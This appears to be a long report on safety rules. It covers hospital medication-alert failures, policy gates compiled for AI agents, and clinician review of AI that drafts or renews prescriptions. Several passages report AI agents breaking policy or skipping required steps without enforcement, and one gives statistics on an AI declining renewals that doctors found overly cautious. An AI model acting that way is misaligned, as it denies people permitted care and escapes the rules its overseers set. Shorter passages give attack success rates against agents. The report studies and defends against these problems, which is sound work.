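At one site, none of the wrong orders produced a warning. The researchers then discovered that someone had turned off all the alerts for an upgrade several months earlier and nobody had turned them back on. Doctors there had been prescribing without them since then, and apparently none had reported it.

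### What a score leaves out

Both tests mainly look for dangerous orders that the system fails to catch. Schiff and colleagues also had doctors enter correct but complicated orders, such as a course of prednisone in falling doses, and the doctors had difficulty with 40 of 72. A hospital could get a perfect score for catching dangerous orders even if its doctors had to type such schedules in the comment box.

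Leapfrog's safe orders help guard against a system that warns about everything, but a few safe orders cannot measure how often false alarms occur. If the test includes ten and the hospital's rules flag 10% of all safe orders, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten triggers a warning. On the ward, the same rules could still produce 20 false alarms for every real warning, as in the earlier example of a broad rule.

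The Leapfrog score also counts a warning as a success whether or not a doctor would heed it. Hospitals do best on allergy checks, but doctors in Alabama overrode nearly all of their allergy alerts. The order that led to the antibiotic overdose at UCSF also produced a warning, so it would have earned the hospital a point in a test. In *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* (Becker's Hospital Review), Leapfrog's president, Leah Binder, acknowledged the gap, saying that "hopefully" the systems also catch errors that could harm real patients.

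The score can also understate a hospital's safety. For example, a hospital gets no credit for pharmacists who reliably catch duplicate orders. Classen and colleagues reply that the test orders come from cases where patients were harmed despite a pharmacist's review.

The best evidence that the score matters is a 2013 study in which hospitals had about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every five points on the test. But well-run hospitals may have better software and, for other reasons, fewer injuries. The study appeared only a year after Leapfrog began giving hospitals public letter grades, which now include the order-entry result. Hospitals that care about their grade have a reason to write rules for the kinds of order in the test and neglect the rest. The time limits and safe orders make cheating harder but do not prevent this kind of tuning. No published result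 shows how much of the rise to 90% comes from it. A hospital could check by writing its own dangerous test orders of kinds that Leapfrog does not use and comparing the two scores.

The grades matter enough to have drawn a lawsuit. *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general accused Leapfrog in November 2026 of passing off unvetted penalties as expert-backed grades.

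### Testing every rule after every change

An annual test would have revealed that one site's alerts were off, but possibly not until months later. Healio's *Safety performance of EHRs vary widely* (2020) reports that the safety researcher Raj Ratwani, in an editorial on the Classen study, urged hospitals to test regularly, particularly after upgrades and downtime. Leapfrog's test also covers only a sample of dangerous orders. It would not have detected the missing lead reminder, which did not depend on a drug order.

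Software engineers deal with this problem by rerunning old tests after each change, which is called regression testing. Wright and colleagues recommended it for hospitals' rules in 2016, and developers can also use it on the coded rules for an AI agent. A hospital could keep two test patients for each rule, one who should trigger the alert and one who should not. For the cyclosporine rule, one patient would take capsules and the other would use eye drops. The Brigham's 201 alerts would have needed 402 test patients, which a computer could check far more easily than a person could.

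Such a test would have caught the failure of the lead rule on the day someone edited it, even if that person was working on another rule. It would also have caught the amiodarone fault, provided the hospital created new test patients each time. A test patient created before November 2009 would have kept the old drug code, so the reminder would have appeared as usual.

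## Written policies compiled into rules for AI agents

People wrote most hospital rules by hand, one at a time. Researchers now use language models to translate a company's whole written policy into rules for a policy gate. They call this compiling, after the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. A typical compiler splits the policy into clauses, translates each clause into a condition on tool calls, and checks the rules before the gate enforces them.

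*PolicyBank* (2026) defines a "policy gap" as any mismatch between a company's written policy and the policy the company actually requires. Errors can also enter when the written policy is compiled into code. Both problems lead to specification failures, but they need different fixes, because a better compiler can't repair a policy that omits what the company wanted.

### A clause about car windows

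Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a compiler for an assistant that controls a car's windows, climate and navigation. One clause in its policy covers what the assistant should do when it switches on the air conditioning. It should "automatically close all windows if they are open more than 20%". The system handles the clause in four steps:

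1. A language model labels the clause as an automatic action and records its trigger, a call to the tool that switches on the air conditioning.
2. The model rewrites the clause in a form that a program can run: read the window positions, find each window open more than 20%, and call the window tool to close it.
3. The compiler checks the rule against the car's real tools. If the closing command would be invalid, the rule becomes advice instead of a firm requirement.
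4. Whenever the assistant drafts an action, a program runs the rule and returns any commands that are missing.

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are 0% and 10% open. The assistant proposes only to start the air conditioning. The program finds two windows above 20% and sends back two commands to close them. It also predicts the effect of the assistant's proposals, so if the assistant plans to start the air conditioning and open every window halfway, the program catches this before any window moves.

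The compiled rule leaves the rear window open at 10%, and another check flags an assistant that also closes that window. But the clause could mean that all the windows should close if any of them is open too far. The carmaker may have meant either, and the compiled rule enforces only the first reading. The rule also differs from the clause in timing. The clause applies at the moment the air conditioning starts, but the published formula keeps the rule active for the rest of the conversation, so the program may order a window shut after a passenger has asked for fresh air.

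In a competition with 30 hidden tasks, the system completed 53.3% of tasks on all three tries, one task more than the organizers' baseline at 50.0%. Its lead was larger on tasks completed at least once, 80.0% against 66.7%. It took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2 for the baseline, which is a long wait for a driver. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can check whether the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

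The window clause is easy to compile because it contains a number and the car reports its window positions. Many clauses have neither a number nor a reported value to check. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract rules from four documents and judge which ones had an objective test for compliance. The share judged to have one was 85.7% for the US health privacy rule and 75.0% for Microsoft's standard on responsible AI, but only 43.6% for a US government framework on AI risk and 33.3% for part of the EU's AI Act. The system also missed rules, covering about three quarters of the passages that human annotators had marked in the privacy rule and 55% of those in the AI Act.

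### From 79 candidate rules to ten

The most detailed count of translation errors comes from *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a paper from the company Corners. They compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent handles tasks such as booking flights and cancelling orders. They mainly used an open model with 26 billion parameters, both to compile the policies and to act as the agent.

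Their compiler produces rules that forbid a call while a condition holds and rules that block a call until a condition holds. The model can choose conditions only from a list that a person has written, with entries such as "the cabin is basic economy". It translates each policy five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that most of the translations agree on.

The five translations produced 79 candidate rules for the airline, of which 10 survived, and 53 for the retailer, of which 5 survived. The compiler merged most of the others as duplicates (42 for the airline and 45 for the retailer) and rejected the rest (27 and 3). Before merging, it had found defects in 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones.

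| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's approval for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads a field that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

The first defect came from a clause that required the agent to authenticate each customer at the start by finding their account from an email address or a name and zip code. The model turned this clause into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The blocked tools included the two lookups that authenticate customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those lookups.

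A rule that checks a missing field may block every call or none. In the airline system, such a rule would have blocked its tool permanently. In a version of the gate for another benchmark, one condition looked for a field called "recipient", but the email tool's field was called "recipients". The software did not count a missing field as a violation, so rules with this kind of mismatch refused nothing in any run.

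The compiler finds all five defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their fields, which takes milliseconds and needs no language model. When Yu and colleagues switched these checks off in a separate extraction, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. A more capable model also made such errors. Six of its 91 candidates read a missing field, and another rule required authentication in the airline system, which has no tool for it. That rule covered all 14 tools and would have refused every call.

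The checks examine one rule at a time, so they miss pairs of rules that each block the tool the other needs. They also can't detect a rule that runs without errors but leaves out part of the policy. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that when a policy limited access to people's "own records" or to pending orders, the generated rules omitted the ownership condition 60% of the time and the status condition 44% of the time. A program that looked for such words in the policy and for matching conditions in the rule cut both figures to zero on the same data.

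### Replaying old conversations

While developing the compiler, Yu and colleagues also tried a telecom policy that required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check because it referred to a real tool and a condition the software could evaluate.

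They caught it by running the rules over recorded conversations from an agent without a gate, much as hospitals run a new alert silently. They counted how often each rule would have refused a call in conversations where the agent completed its task. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to remove the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the line-restoring tool.

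A replay is limited evidence. The agent can complete a task and still break the policy along the way, so some refusals in successful conversations are correct. The recording also continues as if the refusal had never happened, whereas a live agent might have asked the customer a question and tried again. Like a hospital's silent run, a replay doesn't show which cases the rules miss.

Yu and colleagues flagged a rule for repair only if it refused at least 90% of a tool's calls. No airline or retail rule reached that level, but one airline rule was still wrong. The airline's policy says that "basic economy flights cannot be modified", but another clause lets these customers change cabin and keep their flights. The same tool makes both kinds of change, and the compiled rule blocked it for every basic economy booking. In the replay, this rule accounted for 15 of the 43 airline refusals, and all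 15 blocked attempts to change only the cabin. A stronger model reviewed the refusals and found other reasons to reject 11 of these attempts, such as the way the agent had presented the price. The other four should have been allowed.

The reference rules that the researchers wrote by hand contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not expose it. Reading individual refusals revealed the mistake, as it had with the test block in North Carolina.

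### Fewer violations and fewer completed tasks

The gate greatly reduced violations in both domains. The table covers calls that change something, such as a booking or a refund, and a call counts as a policy violation if it breaks the hand-written rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
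| The same, if one "yes" can cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The third row shows how much the results depend on the reading of one clause. Both policies require the agent to list the details of an action and get an explicit "yes". If a customer approves three changes at once, the gate accepts the first and requires a new "yes" for each of the others. Under the looser reading, where one "yes" covers all three, the agent without a gate committed far fewer violations, and the gate's benefit in the last row almost disappears for retail.

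The strict reading can also keep an agent from completing a booking the customer approved. In one conversation, the agent's first attempt at an approved booking failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the approval. The agent could have asked for another "yes", but it apologized and transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the block, arguing that a retry may differ from what the customer approved.

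On the airline tasks, the gated agent made a third as many changes and completed more tasks. The gain for a single attempt could be due to chance, but the gain in tasks completed on two, three or four attempts in a row was statistically significant. Blocking helped because an improper cancellation usually ruined the task. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for an identical one.

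The drawbacks were clearer on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-type tasks that also tests whether outsiders can misdirect an agent. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four domains. The main rule lets the agent act only on targets that the user has named, such as a recipient or a file. In banking, the target can also be anyone in the account's transaction history. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 7–70%, depending on the domain, to at most 3.6%. The table shows how often the agent completed its tasks when nobody was attacking.

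| Kind of work | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email, files and calendar | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The first two losses could be due to chance. In team messaging, users often ask for things like a summary of an article a colleague posted. The agent has to read the channel to find the link, but the rule blocks any link the user did not supply. Like the Philadelphia drug block, the rule is worth having only if few tasks need an exception, and most of the messaging tasks needed one.

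One of the travel rules was instead too weak. The policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had asked for that title and those participants, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. A second translation of the same policy produced a stricter rule, so the result depended partly on chance.

These results come from simulated conversations covering 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, and from a small model that broke the policy far more often than a good commercial agent should. The authors work for the company that built the compiler, and they wrote the rules used to score it. The company has not released the compiler's code. The benchmark's policies are also probably easier to compile than real ones. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous retail policies, describes the policies in the τ-bench series and similar benchmarks as simplified stand-ins,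 written in cleaner language than companies use.

### Stronger agents and longer sequences

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a university-led team (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested a different compiler on the same airline and retail tasks with three much stronger agents. The team writes its rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule lists the facts that together justify a decision. For example, the gate denies a protected call if no approval appears in the record. Because one fact can follow from others, a rule can trace an approval or a piece of data back through many earlier steps.

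With the gate, the three agents' average task completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. The airline gain came from GPT-5.2, which improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5, which improved from 78.5% to 86.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the three without the gate, fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Almost all of the gain was in tasks where the gate had refused at least one call. Agents that break the policy less often have less to gain, so newer models may benefit less.

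The same team tested a system in which several agents consult drug labels to judge whether a type of drug is linked to a health problem. Agents were supposed to register for approval before opening the label database, but without enforcement they skipped this step 40 times in 15 trials. With enforcement, the gate refused them, and they registered and tried again. All 15 answers were still correct, and the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59. This precondition works well because the agent can satisfy it immediately and the refusal explains how.

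Some policies concern the order of events, so a gate that checks one call at a time can't enforce them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiles rules such as "validate a result before another step uses it" and checks them against everything the agent has done so far. In 152 labeled runs, the system detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its flags were correct. That is a far higher share of correct flags than most hospital alerts achieve, but violations were common in those runs. Where violations are rare, most flags could be false alarms, as in hospitals.

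Compiling a policy can also expose faults in it. Li and colleagues applied their system to published packages of agent instructions and tools and found a defect in the specifications of NVIDIA's packages. NVIDIA acknowledged the defect.

Automatic translation also covers more of a policy than people usually have time to code. An earlier team had hand-coded 23 of the 88 rules in a policy for a simulated medical-records agent. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) compiled the whole policy automatically and covered substantially more of it. But the resulting gate blocked between 94% and 100% of the ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. The agent may have broken the policy each time, for instance by never asking for confirmation. The paper measured how much of the policy the rules covered, so its results do not show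 whether an agent could get any work done under those rules.

The main alternative to compiled rules is to have a second language model read the conversation and the policy before each change. Yu and colleagues tested this on the airline tasks and found no significant difference in task completion, with 47.2% for the reviewing model and 47.6% for the gate. The reviewing model made conversations 74% longer, while the gate decided in microseconds. The compiled rules also did slightly better than the team's 16 hand-written rules, under which the agent completed 42.8% of tasks. Speed, cost and the ability to inspect every rule are therefore better arguments for compiling than accuracy is.

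### Clauses with more than one meaning

A compiler can be correct only if the policy has a definite meaning. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the same airline and retail policies and found 17 places where a competent agent could defend more than one action. Fifteen were in the airline policy. For example, customers with basic economy tickets may not change their flights, but they may upgrade to a cabin that allows changes. The policy does not specify whether they may change the flight after upgrading.

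The benchmark's maintainers later revised the tasks that depended on this clause. They allowed the two-step change in one task and refused it in another, without changing the wording. No rule compiled from the clause can match both answers. A human agent would ask a supervisor, and the airline would eventually make a rule.

The retail policy had only two such gaps, and neither affected any task. In one, the agent may modify an order once, but the policy leaves open whether a failed attempt counts. The retailer's software settles most of this by changing the order's status after a modification and rejecting further changes. Cao suggests that complicated policies are harder to build into tools, which leaves more to the agent, though a comparison of two policies can't establish this.

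*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper that shares several authors with the Datalog study, argues more generally that nobody can directly check whether a written policy has been translated into code correctly. In a correct translation, the code would lead to the same decision as the text in every situation the agent could reach, but the text, unlike the code, is ambiguous. Policies seldom define words such as "sensitive" and "trusted". A person or a language model can judge whether the text and the code agree, but that judgment may be wrong, even if the gate then enforces the code reliably.

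Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has this limit. If a policy omits a condition, they write, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent". They recommend checking that every requirement in the text has a rule and that the text supports every rule. The first check would have found the two retail clauses that had no rule. The second might have caught the basic economy rule if the reviewer had also read the clause about cabins.

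Language models are fairly good at checking rules against the policies they came from. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model compared each rule with its source sentence and found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had planted. It also flagged 15 of 58 requirements that were supposed to be correct, and many of those seem to have contained real errors. In one, the rule had turned a request for reviewers to inform a colleague into an automatic action.

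Other systems compile only a policy's logic and leave the judgments it requires to a model or reviewer. In *QUADSENTINEL*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) turn "do not publish sensitive information" into a rule that blocks a call if it publishes something and a language model judges the content sensitive. They report better accuracy and fewer false alarms than with a single guard model. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions about a proposed call and a coded rule combines the answers. These designs suit clauses that depend on judgment, but two reviewers can still disagree about what is sensitive.

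### Where hospitals had the same problem

Most defects in compiled rules have a close counterpart in hospitals. The table matches them by how the rule departs from what the institution wanted.

| Defect in the agent's rules | Hospital case |
|---|---|
| Demands approval even for lookups | Pittsburgh's registration rule, which covered every order |
| Reads a field that does not exist | the thyroid reminder that looked for an old drug code |
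| Covers every tool | the Pennsylvania system that canceled all drug orders at surgery |
| Treats two kinds of change as one | the dose box at UCSF |
| Loses a qualifier such as "their own" | drug lists that included eye drops |
| Tests something weaker than the clause | the barcode scan at UCSF |
| Demands a new "yes" for every change | Hennepin's password for every drug order |
| Comes from clauses that conflict | the wording of the Philadelphia drug alert |
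| Has no rule for a clause at all | dangerous orders that produced no warning in Leapfrog's tests |
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it | none |
| Sets a condition that nothing can satisfy | none |
| Reverses the clause | none |

A failed drug database caused the Brigham's reminders to prescribe aspirin to patients already taking it, so they resemble the reversed payment rule only in their effect. Pittsburgh's rule comes closest to the authentication deadlock, but staff there were able to comply with it.

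All three unmatched defects would quickly stop ordinary work. If a hospital's software had refused every order, staff would have complained within the hour and somebody would have fixed it, probably before any researcher arrived. The absence of these defects from the published cases is therefore only weak evidence that hospitals never wrote such rules. They are also the easiest defects to find in an agent's rules, because comparing the rules with the tool list reveals the first two and a replay reveals the third.

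The defects that hospitals did report tend to let most work continue, and several pass every structural check. Finding those requires someone who knows the subject, for example that basic economy customers may change cabin or that an eye drop doesn't treat the heart. Mayo had trouble finding such a person for many of its alerts, and a company that generates its rules automatically may never have appointed one.

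Compiled rules can also go out of date, as the thyroid reminder did. The NOMOS gate repeats most of its structural checks whenever it loads rules, but it checks for missing fields only when it compiles them. If a company compiles its policy and later renames a tool's field from "recipient" to "recipients", a rule that forbids certain recipients could stop working without any error message. Repeating the missing-field check after every change to the tools would catch this problem.

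## AI agents that prepare medical orders, and the people who approve their actions

A policy gate can enforce only what a program can check, and many medical decisions depend on more than that. Companies that sell AI systems to hospitals therefore mostly have a clinician approve what the system proposes. How well this protects patients depends on what the system can do without approval and what the clinician can see when approving.

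### Reading, drafting and acting alone

| System, late 2026 | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT linked to Epic | reads and summarizes the record | writes every order |
| Epic's assistant, Art | drafts notes and orders | reviews each draft |
| Oracle's clinical agent | drafts orders | approves each order |
| Utah's renewal program, first 250 patients | decides whether to renew a prescription | approves each renewal before the pharmacy gets it |
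| Utah's renewal program, later patients (planned) | renews the prescription | checks some or all renewals afterwards |

Epic is a widely used American medical record system. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the plugin cannot update records, place orders or message patients, and it shows clinicians only the charts they could already open. A wrong summary can still lead a doctor to a wrong order, but the doctor has to write it.

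Epic's own assistant, Art, goes further by listening to an office visit and drafting orders from the conversation. Four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana began using this redesigned visit, called Ergo Visit, on August 3, 2026. Epic describes an appointment in which a physician assistant spent 15 minutes inspecting the incisions of a patient recovering from open heart surgery and giving dietary advice, and Art drafted orders for the ointments and drugs they had discussed. Hughes (2026) reported in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that five more doctors elsewhere were testing the tool. The published evidence is thus a few favorable accounts from early users, relayed by Epic.

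Epic is also giving its agents more to do. In October it released a feature that lets them perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The same month, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz 2026) reported that the company was considering using agents to reduce appointment delays. Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its records in 2027, and *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans 2026) reports a debate about which tasks those agents may perform.

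In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 28% said their organization already had AI agents in regular use, and 72% said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) notes that a digital security company commissioned the survey. Such a company benefits if the problem looks large.

US regulation still mostly assumes that a person makes the decision. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on decision support in January 2026. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), an article for the health record vendors' trade association, lists that guidance among the frameworks that have yet to catch up with software that acts instead of advising. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically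 don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

Agents already do much more in the laboratory than they are allowed to do on hospital wards. Roberts and Kowalczyk cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* on MIRA, an agent that took histories, ordered and interpreted tests, and planned treatment in a simulated record system. Its developers called for safety review and testing in real care before such a system is used on patients. Roberts and Kowalczyk also cite an evaluation of agents on long administrative tasks such as prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve a treatment in advance. The agents had the tools, policies and data they needed but finished the whole task only a fraction of the time, and they did worse when they had to succeed several times in a row.

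Some of that decline is arithmetic. An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts succeeds three times in a row only 51% of the time (0.8³). A hospital that processes the same kind of request all day needs the agent to be right nearly every time, or someone to notice when it isn't.

### A draft as a default for every field

Oracle's agent drafts orders from the conversation during a visit. It also uses the patient's earlier orders, the doctor's favorites and the organization's ordering preferences, according to *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* in Becker's Hospital Review. The draft works like a default for every field, because the doctor corrects whatever looks wrong and leaves the rest.

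AI agents that prepare orders could prevent some of the errors hospitals have had with order entry. In the phenytoin case, software that used the resident's discharge note could have put the right frequency in the order. An agent could also turn a spoken prednisone schedule into four structured steps, which doctors in Massachusetts rarely entered themselves.

But a conversation rarely covers every field in an order. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that she is restarting his water pill. She intends to halve the old dose because his kidneys have weakened, but she doesn't mention the dose. The agent finds the old dose in the record and drafts an order for it. The order looks complete and familiar, so it doesn't make the doctor think about the dose as an empty box would have. An ordinary dose rule gives no warning either, because the old dose is within normal limits.

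A vendor could reduce this risk by marking the fields that came from earlier orders rather than from the visit, so the doctor knows which to check. Otherwise, a hospital can compare drafted orders with typed ones, just as it would compare a default with an empty box.

### Renewing a prescription in Utah

Utah's program is the clearest American attempt to let AI act alone on a medical order. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose software renews existing prescriptions. The software cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure:

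1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label, from which the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a Utah-licensed doctor takes over the case.
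4. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers the request to a doctor.

A doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that doctors would check only 10% of cases in the second phase. The state can amend the plan in writing, so each account may have been accurate at a different time.

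Each change in the review makes a rare error harder to catch. Suppose the program grows to 10,000 renewals a month and 10 of them are dangerous. A random 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all ten (0.9¹⁰), and a 5% sample has a 60% chance. Even when the sample includes one, the patient may already be taking the drug. After the first 250 patients, the pharmacist is the only professional who routinely sees a renewal before the patient gets the drug. Doctronic must label its renewals as coming from an AI, and a pharmacist with doubts can send one to a Doctronic doctor.

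In an April letter, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the program's immediate suspension and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) and has since set up a joint working group with the board. The American College of Physicians argued that a renewal request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a related objection about lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on Doctronic's list, that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure but the software can't.

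### A decision that leaves no prescription

The Surescripts check works when a doctor has changed a prescription, because the change creates a newer one. It works badly when a doctor has told the patient to stop taking a drug, since that creates no new prescription and the old one can still look current. The patient may also have misunderstood the advice, or may want the drug anyway. Staff in Pennsylvania had similar trouble with lapsed antibiotics.

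The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy knows about this weakness. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) contrasts a full medical record, which it calls "a clinical narrative", with the "fill record" in Surescripts. Only the full record reliably contains laboratory results, blood pressure trends and notes about stopped drugs. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the full record or give the patient a free video appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic suggest both options and that patients who decline give a reason.

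One argument for the softer rule is access to care, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A strict rule would probably do less harm than that figure suggests, because those patients could still have taken the free appointment. The office also points out that other routes to a refill use no better information. For example, Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, based on the pharmacy's file. But the office concedes that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and that recent test results matter most for the chronic diseases Doctronic handles.

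The office's main safety argument is weaker. The office expects the full record to add little protection because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring and a doctor reviews every renewal. But doctors' review of renewals before issue was due to end after 250 patients. The same memorandum also proposes that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file before each release, which is hard to reconcile with a list that excludes drugs that need such monitoring.

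### Rules for 192 drugs

The agreement lets Doctronic renew only the 192 drugs on an attached list. Software can check this precondition exactly, provided the list is right. The list gives each drug's name, class and uses, but rarely its form. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they had removed all injectables, yet the list includes medroxyprogesterone for contraception, a use for which American doctors give the drug by injection. The software may well check the form elsewhere. If it relied on the list alone, it could make the same kind of error as the hospital rules that failed to distinguish eye drops from tablets.

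In May the state office proposed extra safeguards for some of the riskier drugs. The safeguards are sensible, but a programmer would need answers to several questions before coding them.

| Proposed safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Remove flecainide and "the antiarrhythmic class more broadly" | whether beta-blockers, diltiazem and verapamil count |
| Ask about bleeding before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel | whether to ask about ticagrelor too |
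| Never let the AI renew a short, tapering course of "corticosteroids, such as methylprednisolone and prednisone" | which of the list's other steroids it covers |

Flecainide is an antiarrhythmic, a drug that treats irregular heartbeats. The usual classification of antiarrhythmics also includes beta-blockers and drugs such as diltiazem. The office wants to remove one drug from the list on a narrow reading, but ten on a broad reading, including metoprolol and atenolol, which many people take for high blood pressure. A doctor would almost certainly choose the narrow reading, and a capable language model probably would too.

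The bleeding rule is more likely to go wrong unnoticed. Ticagrelor prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel and is on Doctronic's list, but it isn't one of the three drugs the office named. If the coded rule covered only those three, checking it against the written policy would reveal no error, and patients on ticagrelor would never be asked the questions. If leaving out ticagrelor was a mistake, it was made in the written policy, before anyone turned it into code.

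### What the reviewing doctors decided

The program was still in its first phase in August 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months, when doctors reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. When the AI declined to renew for clinical reasons, doctors considered it overly cautious 31% of the time.

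The table applies these percentages to 100 requests. It assumes that all of the AI's refusals were for clinical reasons, which may not be true.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI would renew, first doctor agreed | 65.5 |
| AI would renew, only the second doctor agreed | 4.3 |
| AI would renew, neither doctor agreed | 2.2 |
| AI declined, doctor agreed | 19.3 |
| AI declined, doctor thought it overly cautious | 8.7 |

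By the doctors' judgment, wrong blocks were about four times as common as clear missed cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The ratio alone doesn't justify that change, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered and so could not see every missed case. If a patient forgot to mention that a specialist had stopped the drug, the doctor reading the AI's interview would not know either. Like the bedside scan at UCSF, such a review can't catch an error in the information it relies on.

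The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. They had unusual legal protection too. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if it kept to the contract. The agreement gives similar protection to doctors who only serve as the named prescriber and have no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and the state office wants Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denies liability for malpractice. Still, a doctor who can't lose a license over a signature has less reason to read carefully before signing.

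The safety record is encouraging but short. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Even if all 250 patients complete the first phase without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%, by a standard rule of thumb (3 ÷ 250). A doctor checks every renewal in this phase, so the result would provide little evidence about the safety of the planned system without that check.

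### What an approval rate can tell us

An approval and an override have the same practical effect, since in both cases a person lets an order go ahead. Prescribers in Alabama overrode nearly all of their allergy alerts, while Utah's first reviewers approved 91% of the AI's renewals. It is tempting to conclude that the Utah doctors were paying more attention. But the rates also depend on how many of the orders were wrong:

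> approval rate = share of proposals that are right × share of those approved + share that are wrong × share of those approved

If 99% of an agent's proposals are right, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading approves 100%. That difference is too small to show which reviewer is reading the proposals. Two reviewers can even have the same approval rate when only one of them catches the errors. If an agent drafts 1,000 orders and 30 are wrong, a reviewer who rejects those 30 and a reviewer who rejects 30 correct orders both approve 97%.

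| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected | 27 | 1 |
| Right drafts rejected | 10 | 36 |
| Approval rate | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Wrong drafts approved | 3 | 29 |

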